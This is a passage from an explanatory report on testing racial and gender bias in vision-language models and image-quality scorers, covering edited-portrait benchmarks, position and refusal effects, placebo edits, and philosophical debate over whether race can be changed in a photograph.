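| Model | Income | Education | Asking for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

A model with no preference would score about 56%, so these effects are very large. The models tended to pick men for income and women for directions. For income, they often picked white men, and they picked nearly everyone else over Black women.

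The prompt explains much of this, because it instructed the model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even where such judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows instructions would give exactly these answers. The results are good evidence that the models can identify race and gender from a face and have learned what society associates with them, but they don't show much about how the models would treat a job applicant.

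In the second task, the model received one picture and chose a salary bracket or a level of education. This prompt did not mention society. The models mostly put men in higher salary brackets than women, and white people higher than others. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women while Qwen favoured men. DeepSeek gave nearly the same answer to everything.

The evidence for these gaps was much weaker. When the researchers resampled the photographs, the 95% interval for the gender gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the interval for the race gap excluded zero in four. They put more weight on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distribution of answers for one group with the distribution for everyone. Its interval excluded zero in all eight combinations. But this measure cannot be negative, and chance differences between groups push it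 above zero even if the model is unbiased, so that result adds little evidence of bias.

Individual answers were also unstable. Flipping a picture left to right, which should not affect the answers, changed 18% of salary answers and 9% of education answers. Asking for a one-line explanation changed 14% and 18%, respectively. The overall pattern of answers barely changed in either test, but a single changed answer after a race edit is very weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

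Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs. On the study's scale, the divergence for Black people on salary was 19.4 on VisBias and 3.9 on FOCUS. On education, it was 2.5 on VisBias and 4.9 on FOCUS. Clothes and settings may exaggerate a racial gap on one question and hide it on another, although the two sets also show different people.

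The third task is closest to a real decision. The model acted as a hiring manager, received a job title, a short biography and one of the edited portraits, and named a salary. There were 50 biographies for each job, and pairing every portrait with every biography produced 24,000 cases. For Llama, race affected the salary in all six jobs, and the pooled p-value was below 0.001. For GPT-5, the pooled p-value was 0.055, and the effect was significant only for doctors. For Gemini, the pooled p-value was 0.470, but the effect was significant for cooks, nurses and teachers. Gender had no significant pooled effect for any model.

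The researchers note that pooling can hide effects that reverse between jobs. The p-values may also be too small, because each edited face appears with 50 biographies and the analysis treats these largely as separate evidence. One oddly edited face could therefore count 50 times. Twitter's study had the same problem because it reused photographs of 213 white women. On the other hand, the written prompt never mentioned the portrait, so a model could do the task without using the portrait much.

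GPT-5 and Gemini looked extremely biased when asked to imitate society, but only slightly biased, if at all, when asked to set a salary. The tasks differed in format, wording and the amount of other information, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The salary task matters more to an employer.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly recent when the study appeared in January 2026, but OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations. The results for PAIRS and SocialCounterfactuals are for even older models, from 2023 and 2024. All three picture sets can be used to test current models, but the results so far describe only earlier ones.

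### Which picture comes first

FOCUS ran every pair in both orders, so its published figures can be used to separate the effect of content from that of position. In one order, the model chose the first picture 70.0% of the time. With the pictures swapped, it chose the first 32.2% of the time, so it chose the picture that had originally been first 67.8% of the time. Averaging 70.0% and 67.8% gives 68.9%, the rate at which the model chose that picture with order balanced out. Half the difference between the two figures, 1.1 points, is the advantage of going first.

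The 95% interval for that advantage runs from −6 to +8 points, which on its own rules out only a large effect. An interval this wide corresponds to about 180 answers, far fewer than the study collected. The full set of pairs gives better evidence, since the choice depended on the order only about 3% of the time among pairs with two valid answers.

Other measurements found far more position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among several images picked the first one in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. When meaningless codes replaced the letters A to D, the figure was 51.8%, so a preference for the letter A alone does not explain the result.

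*TASTE* (2026) tested six open models on pairs of graphic designs. When the two designs swapped places, the models chose the same position as before in 44% of pairs at best (Gemma 3 27B) and 87% at worst (Kimi-VL). Within the Qwen3-VL family, the rate fell as model size increased, from 78% to 68% to 46%. A model guessing at random would choose the same position half the time, so the 44% rate could come from random guessing, but the 87% rate must come largely from position.

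The gap between these studies and FOCUS probably reflects how close the choices were. Position matters most when neither picture is strongly preferred. Professional designers often disagreed about the designs in *TASTE*, while FOCUS asked about strong stereotypes. Tests for subtle bias are therefore the most exposed to position effects.

Testers can't assume that the first picture always benefits. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared texts instead of pictures, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 908 cases when the order was swapped. It favoured whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little preference for either position. Joining two pictures into one does not avoid the problem, since *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that open models, including one tuned for Arabic, tend to describe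 such pictures from left to right.

If the model's probabilities are available, it is better to average their log-odds, because a constant advantage for one position is more likely to be additive on that scale. For example, if a model picks A with a probability of 95% when A is first and 60% when A is second, the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41. Half their sum is 1.67, so A would win 84% of the time with no position effect. Half their difference is 1.27, so the first of two equally good pictures would win 78% of the time. Reporting only the 84% would hide this position bias, which is a serious fault in the model.

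*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum of log-odds to rank pictures and shows why testers should compare only two at a time. Adding a third or fourth picture that loses to both A and B can switch the model's choice from A to B. In five open models, whether the choice switched varied much more across different poor pictures than across near-identical copies of one picture. Averaging over the order of the pictures did not remove the effect.

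Many studies drop pairs whose answer changes with the order, as FOCUS did. This can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose position decides 70 of 100 pairs, and the white face wins 20 of the other 30 and the Black face 10. Dropping the 70 gives the white face 67% of the wins. Counting them as ties, as *TASTE* does, gives it 55%. FOCUS dropped so few pairs that this hardly affects its result, but studies should always report the share of dropped pairs beside the result.

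### Refusals

FOCUS lost many more pairs to refusals, which made up 87% of the discarded comparisons. The discard rate was 9% for education, 13% for income and 35% for asking directions. For directions, it also varied by about 11 points between races. If a group won 60% of the remaining pairs on that question, its share of all pairs could range from 39% to 74%, depending on which group would have won the discarded pairs.

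Scoring a refusal as zero, as PAIRS does, creates a different problem, because refusals shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a model calls white people high-status (scored 1) in 70% of its answers and Black people in 50%, and low-status (scored −1) otherwise. Their average scores are 0.4 and 0. If the model declines 40% of the questions about each group, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24, and if it declines all of them, the gap disappears. One model in PAIRS declined about 40% of the status questions. Declining may well be the right response, but it does not show how the model behaves when it does answer.

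In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible and showed them to four open models. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four almost always answered in gender-neutral terms. When required to guess the person's gender in one word, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A forced guess may exaggerate a slight lean, but the neutral descriptions did not show any lean.

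Models can also refuse questions about some groups more often than others. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51% of questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, while four of the six models refused hardly any. In a study of 57 million answers, Howard and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused one prompt 4% to 6% of the time for obese people, about five times its rate for others. Those refusals made its remaining answers look less toxic. Refusals also vary from run to run. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each request to alter a picture five times and found that Gemini's refusals were more consistent than GPT's.

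Refusals can also be unequal when there is no picture. *Hearsay* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to diagnose medical scans without attaching the scans. In six of nine combinations of model and scan type, the refusal rate depended on the patient's described age, race or gender.

A tester can avoid refusals by asking about something other than the person in the picture. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presented the picture as information about the user, then asked for a story, an explanation of a term or an exam answer. None of the models refused, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the tester could compare the responses for different users. Such requests are also closer to ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to guess a stranger's income.

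### Using one model to edit the pictures that test another

Image editors have biases of their own. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three open editors to show people in various jobs and situations, without mentioning race or skin. AI graders judged that 62% to 71% of the 5,040 results had lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people.

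Human raters confirmed that skin-tone changes differed by race, but on a sample of 500 pictures they saw only about a third as much lightening on average as the AI graders did. They also gave the editor lower marks for carrying out the request. AI graders can therefore overstate unwanted changes in AI edits and understate failures to make the requested ones.

FOCUS used a different editor and asked for race changes explicitly, so these rates do not carry over, but the same kind of fault could still affect its results. If the editor makes Black faces too pale, the test will understate the effect of skin tone. If it makes one group look older or more tired, the test will confuse the effect of race with that of apparent age or health. GPT-4o's success in naming the intended race does not rule out these faults, because a caricature would be even easier to recognise.

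Using related models is also a risk. Google made both the FOCUS editor and Gemini, one of the models tested. If the two were trained on similar pictures, the editor may give a Latino lawyer the same features that Gemini associates with a certain salary, and other faces might give a different result.

Chen and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice task with an OpenAI editor on 12 of the photographs and concluded that the broad pattern held. For both race and gender, the gaps had the same direction with both editors between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and question. Chance alone would give 50%. Each comparison used only two photographs per job, so chance may explain much of the disagreement, but the check gives little assurance about the direction of any particular gap.

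More photographs and human ratings of apparent age, expression and health would help, as they did for the generated faces in the tests of gender classifiers. FOCUS has only one edit of each photograph per target group, so an effect of race can look the same as an accident of one edit. Editing each photograph several times for the same group would show how much the answers vary from one edit to the next.

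## Image-quality scorers and the check with placebo edits

Editing a photograph can change how a model scores it, even when the edit has nothing to do with the person in it. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, published in August 2026 by Mingyang Xu of Peking University, measured this effect in four models that rate pictures. Xu changed the lightness of a person's skin, then made the same change everywhere except the skin. Xu edited the skin on both generated and real faces. One model appeared to prefer darker skin on the generated faces, but this preference reversed on the real ones.

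### What the scorers do

An image-quality scorer rates how good a picture looks with a single number. *LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes one that the non-profit LAION built to predict how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION ran it on a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the pictures that scored at least 5.

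The other three scorers that Xu tested (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2) were trained on people's preferences among generated pictures, and take a text prompt as well as the picture. Developers use such scorers to pick the best of several outputs, to compare generators and to train a generator towards higher scores. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found that at least ten of the 18 models on a leading leaderboard of open image generators in August 2026 had some training on human preferences.

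*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the origins of LAION's scorer. About 60% of the scorer's training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, and its creator chose the design partly by looking at which results he liked. It gives high scores to realistic landscapes, city views and portraits. Pictures whose captions mention women pass the 6.5 cut-off more often than expected by chance, and those whose captions mention men pass less often. Because the study compares different pictures, the gap could come from the people in them or from how photographers light and pose them.

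### Seven versions of each face

Xu tried to remove such differences by comparing each picture only with edited copies of itself. The 210 real faces came from FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by race, and included 30 from each of seven groups. The 54 generated faces came from the image generator SDXL and covered three scenes, three random starting points and six skin tones.

The edits used a colour scale called CIELAB, in which lightness, written L\*, runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, which also uses the scale for skin, explains that its designers wanted distances on it to match the colour differences people see. The steps were:

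1. Software marks the skin in the picture.
2. It shifts the lightness of the skin by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 or 15 units, blending the change at the edges and leaving everything else alone.
3. Each scorer rates all seven versions, with the neutral prompt "a photo" if it needs a text.
4. The score of the original is subtracted from the score of each edited version.

To measure the resulting skin tone, Xu used the individual typology angle, or ITA:

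ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π,

where b\* measures how yellow the colour is, as opposed to blue. A higher angle means lighter skin. Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 15 has an angle of 45°. Darkening it by 15 units lowers the angle to 0°, but lightening it by 15 units raises it only to about 63°.

Thong and colleagues point out that the angle was first meant for studying how white people's skin tans and does not fully describe skin colour. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) adds that angles from different studies are comparable only if researchers know and correct for the lighting and cameras. Neither problem affects the score differences in step 4, because Xu set the lightness shifts directly. But a one-unit change in lightness moved the angle by about 2° on the real faces and 3.4° on the generated ones, so results in degrees are harder to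 compare between the two sets.

### A preference that reversed on real faces

Xu calls the difference between the effects of lightening and darkening the "asymmetry". It is positive if lighter skin scores higher and negative if darker skin does. Xu also used each scorer to pick the best of four candidate pictures, and measured how much the skin tone in the chosen picture differed from that of a random choice. In the table, "ns" marks results that chance could explain.

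| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Drift, generated faces | Drift, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (ns) |
| PickScore | −0.051 (ns) | −0.008 (ns) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (ns) | +0.016 (ns) | −0.2° (ns) | −1.3° (ns) |

On generated faces, LAION's scorer gave higher scores to darker skin, and the faces it chose were about one step darker on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale than faces chosen at random. On real faces, it gave slightly higher scores to lighter skin, and its choices were no longer darker than random ones. Testing only generated faces would have suggested a strong preference for dark skin that did not hold for photographs.

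Xu compared the average penalty for editing, the asymmetry and the drift on both sets for each of the four scorers. Only four of these 12 comparisons showed a reversal, with statistically significant results of opposite sign on the two sets. Three of the reversals came from HPSv2, and the other was the asymmetry of LAION's scorer. Two other effects vanished on real faces, and two shrank. The remaining four were unclear on at least one set and did not meet the test for a reversal or a disappearance.

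Xu treats HPSv2's asymmetries, though not its drift, as negligible because the numbers are small. But the scorers use different scales, and LAION's scores run from about 1 to 10. In a test by Mannering and colleagues, a later version of HPSv2 scored an attractive generated face 0.30 and an unattractive one 0.26. If Xu used raw scores, as the figures suggest, an asymmetry of 0.0022 is about a twentieth of that gap. This is small but enough to help explain why HPSv2's choices on real faces drifted towards lighter skin.

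An asymmetry of 0.032 on LAION's scale can also matter if the cut-off is strict. Schuhmann reports that 3 million pictures scored at least 6.25 and only 625,000 scored at least 6.5. If the count falls at a steady percentage rate between those scores, a group whose pictures score 0.032 higher than another's will have about 22% more of them above 6.5. At a cut-off of 5, the same calculation, using the counts above 4.75 and 5, gives about 6%.

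### Why generated faces gave a different answer

Xu blames the generator, which changes the lighting and composition when it generates people with different skin tones. That would distort a comparison between two generated pictures, but Xu compared each picture with edited copies of itself, which kept the same composition. The generated faces may instead have shared some feature that made darkening an improvement, such as skin that was too bright for the scene. In that case, LAION's scorer does give SDXL's faces higher scores when their skin is darker, but it would be a mistake to assume that it does the same for faces in photographs.

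The right set of faces therefore depends on how developers use the scorer. Real photographs are the better test for a scorer used to filter pictures from the web, and generated pictures are better for one used to choose among a generator's outputs. Mannering and colleagues note that most human-preference scorers were trained only on generated pictures, so real photographs differ from their training data.

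The two sets also differed in size and variety. The 54 generated faces came from only nine combinations of scene and starting point, so a quirk of one scene could affect many of them. Repeating the test with a second generator would show whether the preference for darker skin was specific to SDXL.

### The placebo edit

On real faces, LAION's scorer and PickScore rated the originals close to the top, and both lightening and darkening the skin lowered the score. The average drop was 0.074 for LAION's scorer and 0.088 for PickScore. The drop for LAION's scorer was more than twice the asymmetry between lightening and darkening.

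The penalty could be a response to skin or to editing in general. To find out which, Xu used a placebo edit, an edit of the same kind and size as the tested one but made where it should not matter. It shifted the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts as the tested edit. AlgorithmWatch's thermometer test had no such control.

Xu also rotated the colours of the whole picture and, separately, blurred it. The table gives the average penalty for each edit on the real faces. A negative number means the edit raised the score.

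| Scorer | Lightness of skin | Lightness outside skin | Colour rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |
| ImageReward | 0.012 (ns) | 0.010 (ns) | −0.040 | 0.162 |

The placebo edit lowered the score from LAION's scorer 0.81 times as much as the skin edit did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.19. For PickScore the ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.62. Because both intervals include 1, much of the drop in score after the skin edit probably had nothing to do with skin.

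Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", meaning that the unaltered picture scores higher. The name could mislead, because a scorer is not given the original when it rates an edited copy, so it must be responding to something in the copy itself. That may be a mismatch between the face and its surroundings, since lightening only one of them makes the lighting less consistent. Both edits also change the contrast between face and background, which may have affected Twitter's cropper.

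The colour rotation changed the whole picture, so it created no such mismatch, yet it lowered PickScore's ratings about as much as the skin edit did. Mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation for PickScore. The rotation lowered the LAION scorer's ratings less than half as much as the skin edit did, so mismatch could explain more of the drop there. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture by the same 15 units would test this more directly.

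Editing does not always lower the score. PickScore gave blurred pictures higher scores, and HPSv2 penalised none of the four edits. On real faces, only two of the four scorers clearly showed penalties in both directions, so a tester has to run the placebo on each scorer separately.

### What a tester who edited in one direction would conclude

Suppose that a lightness shift of 15 units costs e points simply because it is an edit, and that lighter skin is worth s points. The score then changes by

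s − e when the tester lightens the skin, and −s − e when the tester darkens it.

The simplest reading of Xu's description is that e is the average penalty and s is half the asymmetry. On that reading, the real-face results for LAION's scorer give e = 0.074 and s = 0.016.

| Edit | Change in score | What the tester would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lightening only | 0.016 − 0.074 = −0.058 | The scorer favours darker skin |
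| Darkening only | −0.016 − 0.074 = −0.090 | The scorer favours lighter skin |

The two testers would reach opposite conclusions about the same scorer. The one who only darkened the skin would get the direction of the effect right but overstate its size more than fivefold. More photographs would not help either of them, because editing itself lowers the score in every comparison.

A tester who makes both a lightened and a darkened copy can separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of editing, in the same way as content and position. Half the difference between the two changes in score is the effect of skin tone, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is the amount by which editing itself lowers the score. Comparing the lightened copy with the darkened one, without the original, also works because editing has lowered both scores. The FOCUS set of edited portraits left out its originals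 for a similar reason.

This correction assumes that lightening and darkening do equal damage. If lightening lowered the score by 0.058 and darkening by 0.090 for reasons unrelated to skin, such as lost detail in the shadows, the scorer could have no skin-tone bias and still produce Xu's figures. The tester could help check for this by comparing the lightening and darkening halves of the placebo. Xu compares the placebos by their average penalty, which leaves this possibility open.

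### Other placebos, and tests without edits

A placebo should match the kind of damage the real edit might do. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an AI image editor to remove objects from 500 pictures. As a control, the researchers gave the same editor the same pictures and told it to change nothing. The tested model's answers shifted much less after this than after the removals, so the editor's redrawing of the pictures did not explain the result. Changing the lightness of the background would have been a poor control because it does not involve the editor.

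People who check edits may also need a placebo. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) asked labellers whether a cosmetic change had affected how well an edited picture followed its instruction. In some of the 180 pairs, one picture was only a re-saved copy of the other, with no visible change, and the labellers did not know which pairs these were. How often they reported a difference in those pairs is their false-alarm rate. The same check would have been useful for the single coder who described the faces in Twitter's bias contest.

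Mannering and colleagues changed 40 features, one at a time, in 100 faces. For four of the five human-preference scorers they tested, the score was most closely linked to the feature labelled "attractive", with a correlation of 0.68 for one version of HPSv2. They edited in both directions, so equal damage to the images on each side would have cancelled out. But the editing tool might have drawn attractive faces more cleanly than unattractive ones, a problem that unedited photographs avoid.

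They therefore used HPSv3, a scorer trained partly on real pictures, to score two sets of real photographs that had attractiveness ratings. The scores and ratings had a correlation of 0.35 in each set. Editing damage cannot explain this, because the photographs were unedited, but they show different people, so make-up, lighting and the photographer's skill may explain some of it. The edited and unedited tests have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is more convincing than a result from only one.

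### Body shape and differences between groups

Xu tried to test body shape in the same way, by stretching or squeezing the torso in 54 generated pictures. Three of the four scorers gave lower scores after both changes. But stretching a torso also distorts the picture, and scores fell as the distortion grew. After Xu adjusted for distortion, only PickScore still showed a clear effect of width.

The software's measure of body width hardly changed when Xu stretched the torso, so it could not show much about width either. Xu concludes that the test measures a response to distortion, not bias about bodies. In a small trial with 311 photographs of athletes, two scorers at first seemed to respond to body shape. But the photographs showed only 62 people, and the effects were no longer clear once Xu allowed for height, sex and sport.

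Xu also checked whether the scorers responded differently to lightness edits on different racial groups. For LAION's scorer, the gap between East Asian and Indian faces was not significant after Xu corrected for having picked the largest gap among 21 pairs of groups, although the uncorrected p-value was 0.014. Only HPSv2's differences remained significant after correction. Its scores showed lightening doing better than darkening for white and Middle Eastern faces, and worse for Black faces. With 30 faces per group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the other scorers.

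### Changing a person's whole appearance

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed far more than skin lightness, using three sets of generated pictures in which the people differ in perceived race or gender: PAIRS, SocialCounterfactuals and the faces Liang and colleagues made to test face recognition. Five scorers rated each picture against prompts such as "a photo of an honest person" or the name of a job. The researchers ranked the versions within each matched set and averaged the ranks for each racial group.

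ImageReward and the HPS family of scorers, which includes HPSv2, ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest. They did so even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so a link between white people and praise doesn't fully explain the ranking. Another scorer, VQAScore, ranked white people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. The scores also tended to favour men in occupations where most American workers are men, and women where most are women.

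The researchers then used the scorers to steer image generators. They searched for random starting points from which a prompt such as "photo of a doctor" produced a person of a chosen race and gender, then adjusted each starting point to raise the score. With HPS, 89% of the pictures that had not shown a white person showed one afterwards, compared with 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Pictures that had shown a white person almost always still did.

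Running the process in reverse, to lower the score, mostly left people's apparent race unchanged or made them look Black. This check works much like a placebo, because if any adjustment of the starting point tended to produce white faces, the reverse run should have produced them too. A version of CLIP assigned the racial labels by comparing each picture with portraits from the Chicago Face Database. HPS is also built on CLIP, so human raters would have made the evidence stronger. Mannering and colleagues used a different classifier and found that training a face generator with PickScore often turned non-white faces white.

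Steering with PickScore also raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, even though the prompts described everyday scenes such as eating a pizza. The share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Xu's paper says that its results neither confirm nor refute the audit, although its title seems to contradict it. Xu moved skin lightness by at most 15 units and left the hair and facial features alone, while the audit's pictures changed all three together. If lighter skin added 0.01 to a score, and the hair and features of a typical white face added another 0.15, Xu's method would correctly find an effect of 0.01 and the audit would correctly find one of 0.16.

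The audit's rankings suggest that something like this is happening. A scorer that only favoured light skin would probably rank Asian people close to white people, but HPS and ImageReward ranked them last. ImageReward also showed no clear preference for lighter or darker skin in Xu's test, yet it ranked white people first in the audit. The prompts also differed, as Xu used "a photo" throughout and the audit named traits and jobs.

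Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone as a proxy for race but decided against it, because their estimates of skin tone changed too much with the lighting and shading of generated pictures, and because skin tone leaves out other cues such as hair texture. Xu's reversal supports the first concern, because it shows how much a result about skin can depend on the generator.

The same concern applies to the audit, because all its matched pictures were generated. The researchers acknowledge that the versions sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background. If a generator draws white faces more cleanly than Asian ones, a scorer that responds only to quality will rank white faces higher. A placebo for this kind of test would be to generate several people of the same race in each scene, so that the face changes but the perceived race does not. Human ratings of picture quality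 could show whether the generator drew one group less well.

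## Whether race can be changed in a photograph

Xu's placebo study changed the lightness of people's skin, and the audit of the same kind of scorer changed their whole appearance. Some philosophers and legal scholars would say that neither study changed race. A paired test assumes that a tester can change a person's race and leave everything else the same, and these scholars doubt that race can be changed separately in this way.

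The assumption that race can be changed while everything else stays the same is older than image software. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces it to a US court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites in support of a causal theory of discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

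### The objection to treating race as a cause

Statisticians raised an early form of the objection when they argued that nobody can assign a race to a person in an experiment, and that most facts about an adult, such as schooling, income and way of speaking, come after birth and partly result from the person's race. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) treats the difficulty of assigning race as a practical one that researchers can get round. The comedian Eddie Murphy did so in a 1984 television sketch by putting on white make-up. In the sketch, his character, "Mr. White", gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification.

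Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, objects more fundamentally that researchers can isolate race only by treating it as something a person could gain or lose while staying otherwise identical, such as a skin colour or a name. Most academics and judges, however, say they accept that slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools produced racial categories. On that view, race consists of the social meanings attached to skin colour and names, which are only signs of it. Changing a sign therefore changes what the rest of a person's application means, even if every word stays the same.

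Suppose a researcher wants to give a Black and a white job applicant equal schooling. If both list a high-school diploma, an employer who knows about the neglect of schools in Black neighbourhoods may value the two diplomas differently. If the Black applicant's diploma comes from a mostly white school, the employer may make other assumptions. Clothes raise the same problem, because a man and a woman applying for a job in identical skirts do not make the same impression. The Bavarian reporter's test with a black bra showed how two image services rated a bra on a man, but they might have rated it differently on a woman.

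Kohler-Hausmann also argues that a difference in treatment is not enough to define discrimination. A police officer who arrests people because of their freckles is irrational and unfair, but we object to racial discrimination also because of the history and present standing of the groups involved. Twitter's cropper may have responded only to contrast, much as someone might dislike the look of freckles. But even if a test found the same percentages for both, a cropper that tended to leave out freckled people would be a nuisance, whereas one that leaves out Black people adds to a long record of exclusion.

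Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to the causal diagrams that researchers use to define fair software. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one causal link without changing the others. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's diagram treats sex as separate from choice of department and as an influence on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that people's idea of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means in society, so a researcher cannot remove that idea and still have the same category.

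They use religion as an example. Belief in the resurrection is part of what makes up Catholicism, just as hydrogen is part of what makes up water. Neither the belief nor the religion causes the other. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular diagram would show Catholicism as unchanged.

A tester can still edit a photograph to give the same man darker skin, and if the software's label then changes, the edit changed it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly grant that an individual Catholic can reject papal infallibility. They object to calling the change in the label the effect of race.

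In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider the claim that a woman called Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. To judge it, someone has to decide which non-Latina Nora to imagine, and the choice can make the claim true or false. This difficulty matters more for AI-edited pictures. An instruction to make a man in a photograph look white has many possible results, with different noses, hair and apparent ages, and the editor returns one of them. The tester can reduce the problem by making several versions, but still has to decide which ones count as the same man.

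They offer a ten-item checklist for anyone making such comparisons. Its questions include what the researcher thinks race is, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The most widely accepted reply is to study a decision-maker's perception of race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, show that this deals with both of the statisticians' problems. A researcher can change how an employer perceives an applicant's race, and can treat everything that happened before that perception as given.

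Greiner had described two limits of this approach in earlier blog posts. In *Causation and Manipulation, V* (2006), he wrote that it needs a specific decision-maker, such as the jury in a death-penalty case, and does not work for "the public". In *Timing Is Everything*, he added that it works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events. We usually don't blame an employer for unequal schools. But if a university's female students show less interest in sport, we may not want it to spend less on women's sport for that reason, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interest.

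Image software easily meets the requirement for a specific decision-maker, and a tester can often submit both versions of a picture without the first affecting the result for the second. Deciding which failures to excuse is harder. A company that sells only face-tracking software could reasonably ask for equally good pictures of everyone, but HP could not, because it also sold the webcam.

A photo test of this kind can support the claim that a system's output changes when the picture contains signals that lead people to see a different race. This claim can hold even if the software has no concept of race. Even for human decision-makers, Kohler-Hausmann prefers the term "signaled race" because researchers control the signal but not what anyone perceives.

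The tester also has to check that the edit changed the race viewers perceive. The economist Rose (2023) argues that researchers should measure how much perceived race differs between the people they compare, instead of relying on the race recorded in the data. Suppose 10% of viewers see the person in the original photograph as Black, and 40% do after a skin edit that lowers the score by 0.03. Dividing 0.03 by the 0.30 increase in that share gives an effect of 0.10 for a complete change of perceived race. This calculation is valid only if the edit affects the score solely through perceived race and in proportion to it. A cropper that responds to contrast would violate that condition, because the edit could change the score by changing the contrast, so its tester should report the 0.03 and the viewers' ratings separately.

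Kohler-Hausmann objects that this reply also assumes that how the decision-maker comes to perceive race doesn't affect the outcome. A tester can check this assumption for a vision-language model by signalling race with a face in one test and a name in another. If the two signals produce different racial gaps in the model's suggested salaries, the effect of perceived race depends on how race is signalled.

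### Changing one element at a time

Sen and Wasow (2016) reply in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* by dividing race into elements, some of which a researcher can vary. They recommend studies that expose people to a racial cue and studies that compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

Wasow's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), use surnames as an example of a cue. About 90% of Americans called Washington are Black and 5% are white, while 97% of those called Krueger are white. The slides also quote research suggesting that the importance of an element depends on the country. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more of the economic differences between people than racial categories do, while in Guatemala the categories play a larger role.

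The bundle view fits skin-only edits well because someone testing a gender classifier can say that darker skin made it more likely to label faces "male", without claiming to have measured the effect of race. A tester could also vary skin tone only among faces that viewers all see as Black, to find out whether the system favours lighter-skinned Black people.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor suggests each stick would have the same effect regardless of the others. That assumption is false if race has its effects because of how the elements combine. Suppose darker skin alone lowers a score by 0.01 and different facial features alone lower it by 0.02, but the two together lower it by 0.10. Adding the separate results would give 0.03 and miss most of the effect.

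A crossed design, which tests every combination of skin and features, can show whether the two interact in a software system's scores. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that even the word "interaction" is misleading for human perception. They compare it to explaining the effect of reading a word by an interaction between its first letter and the rest. They may be right about people, but a tester can still report a system's score for each combination.

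### Job applications that differ only in the name

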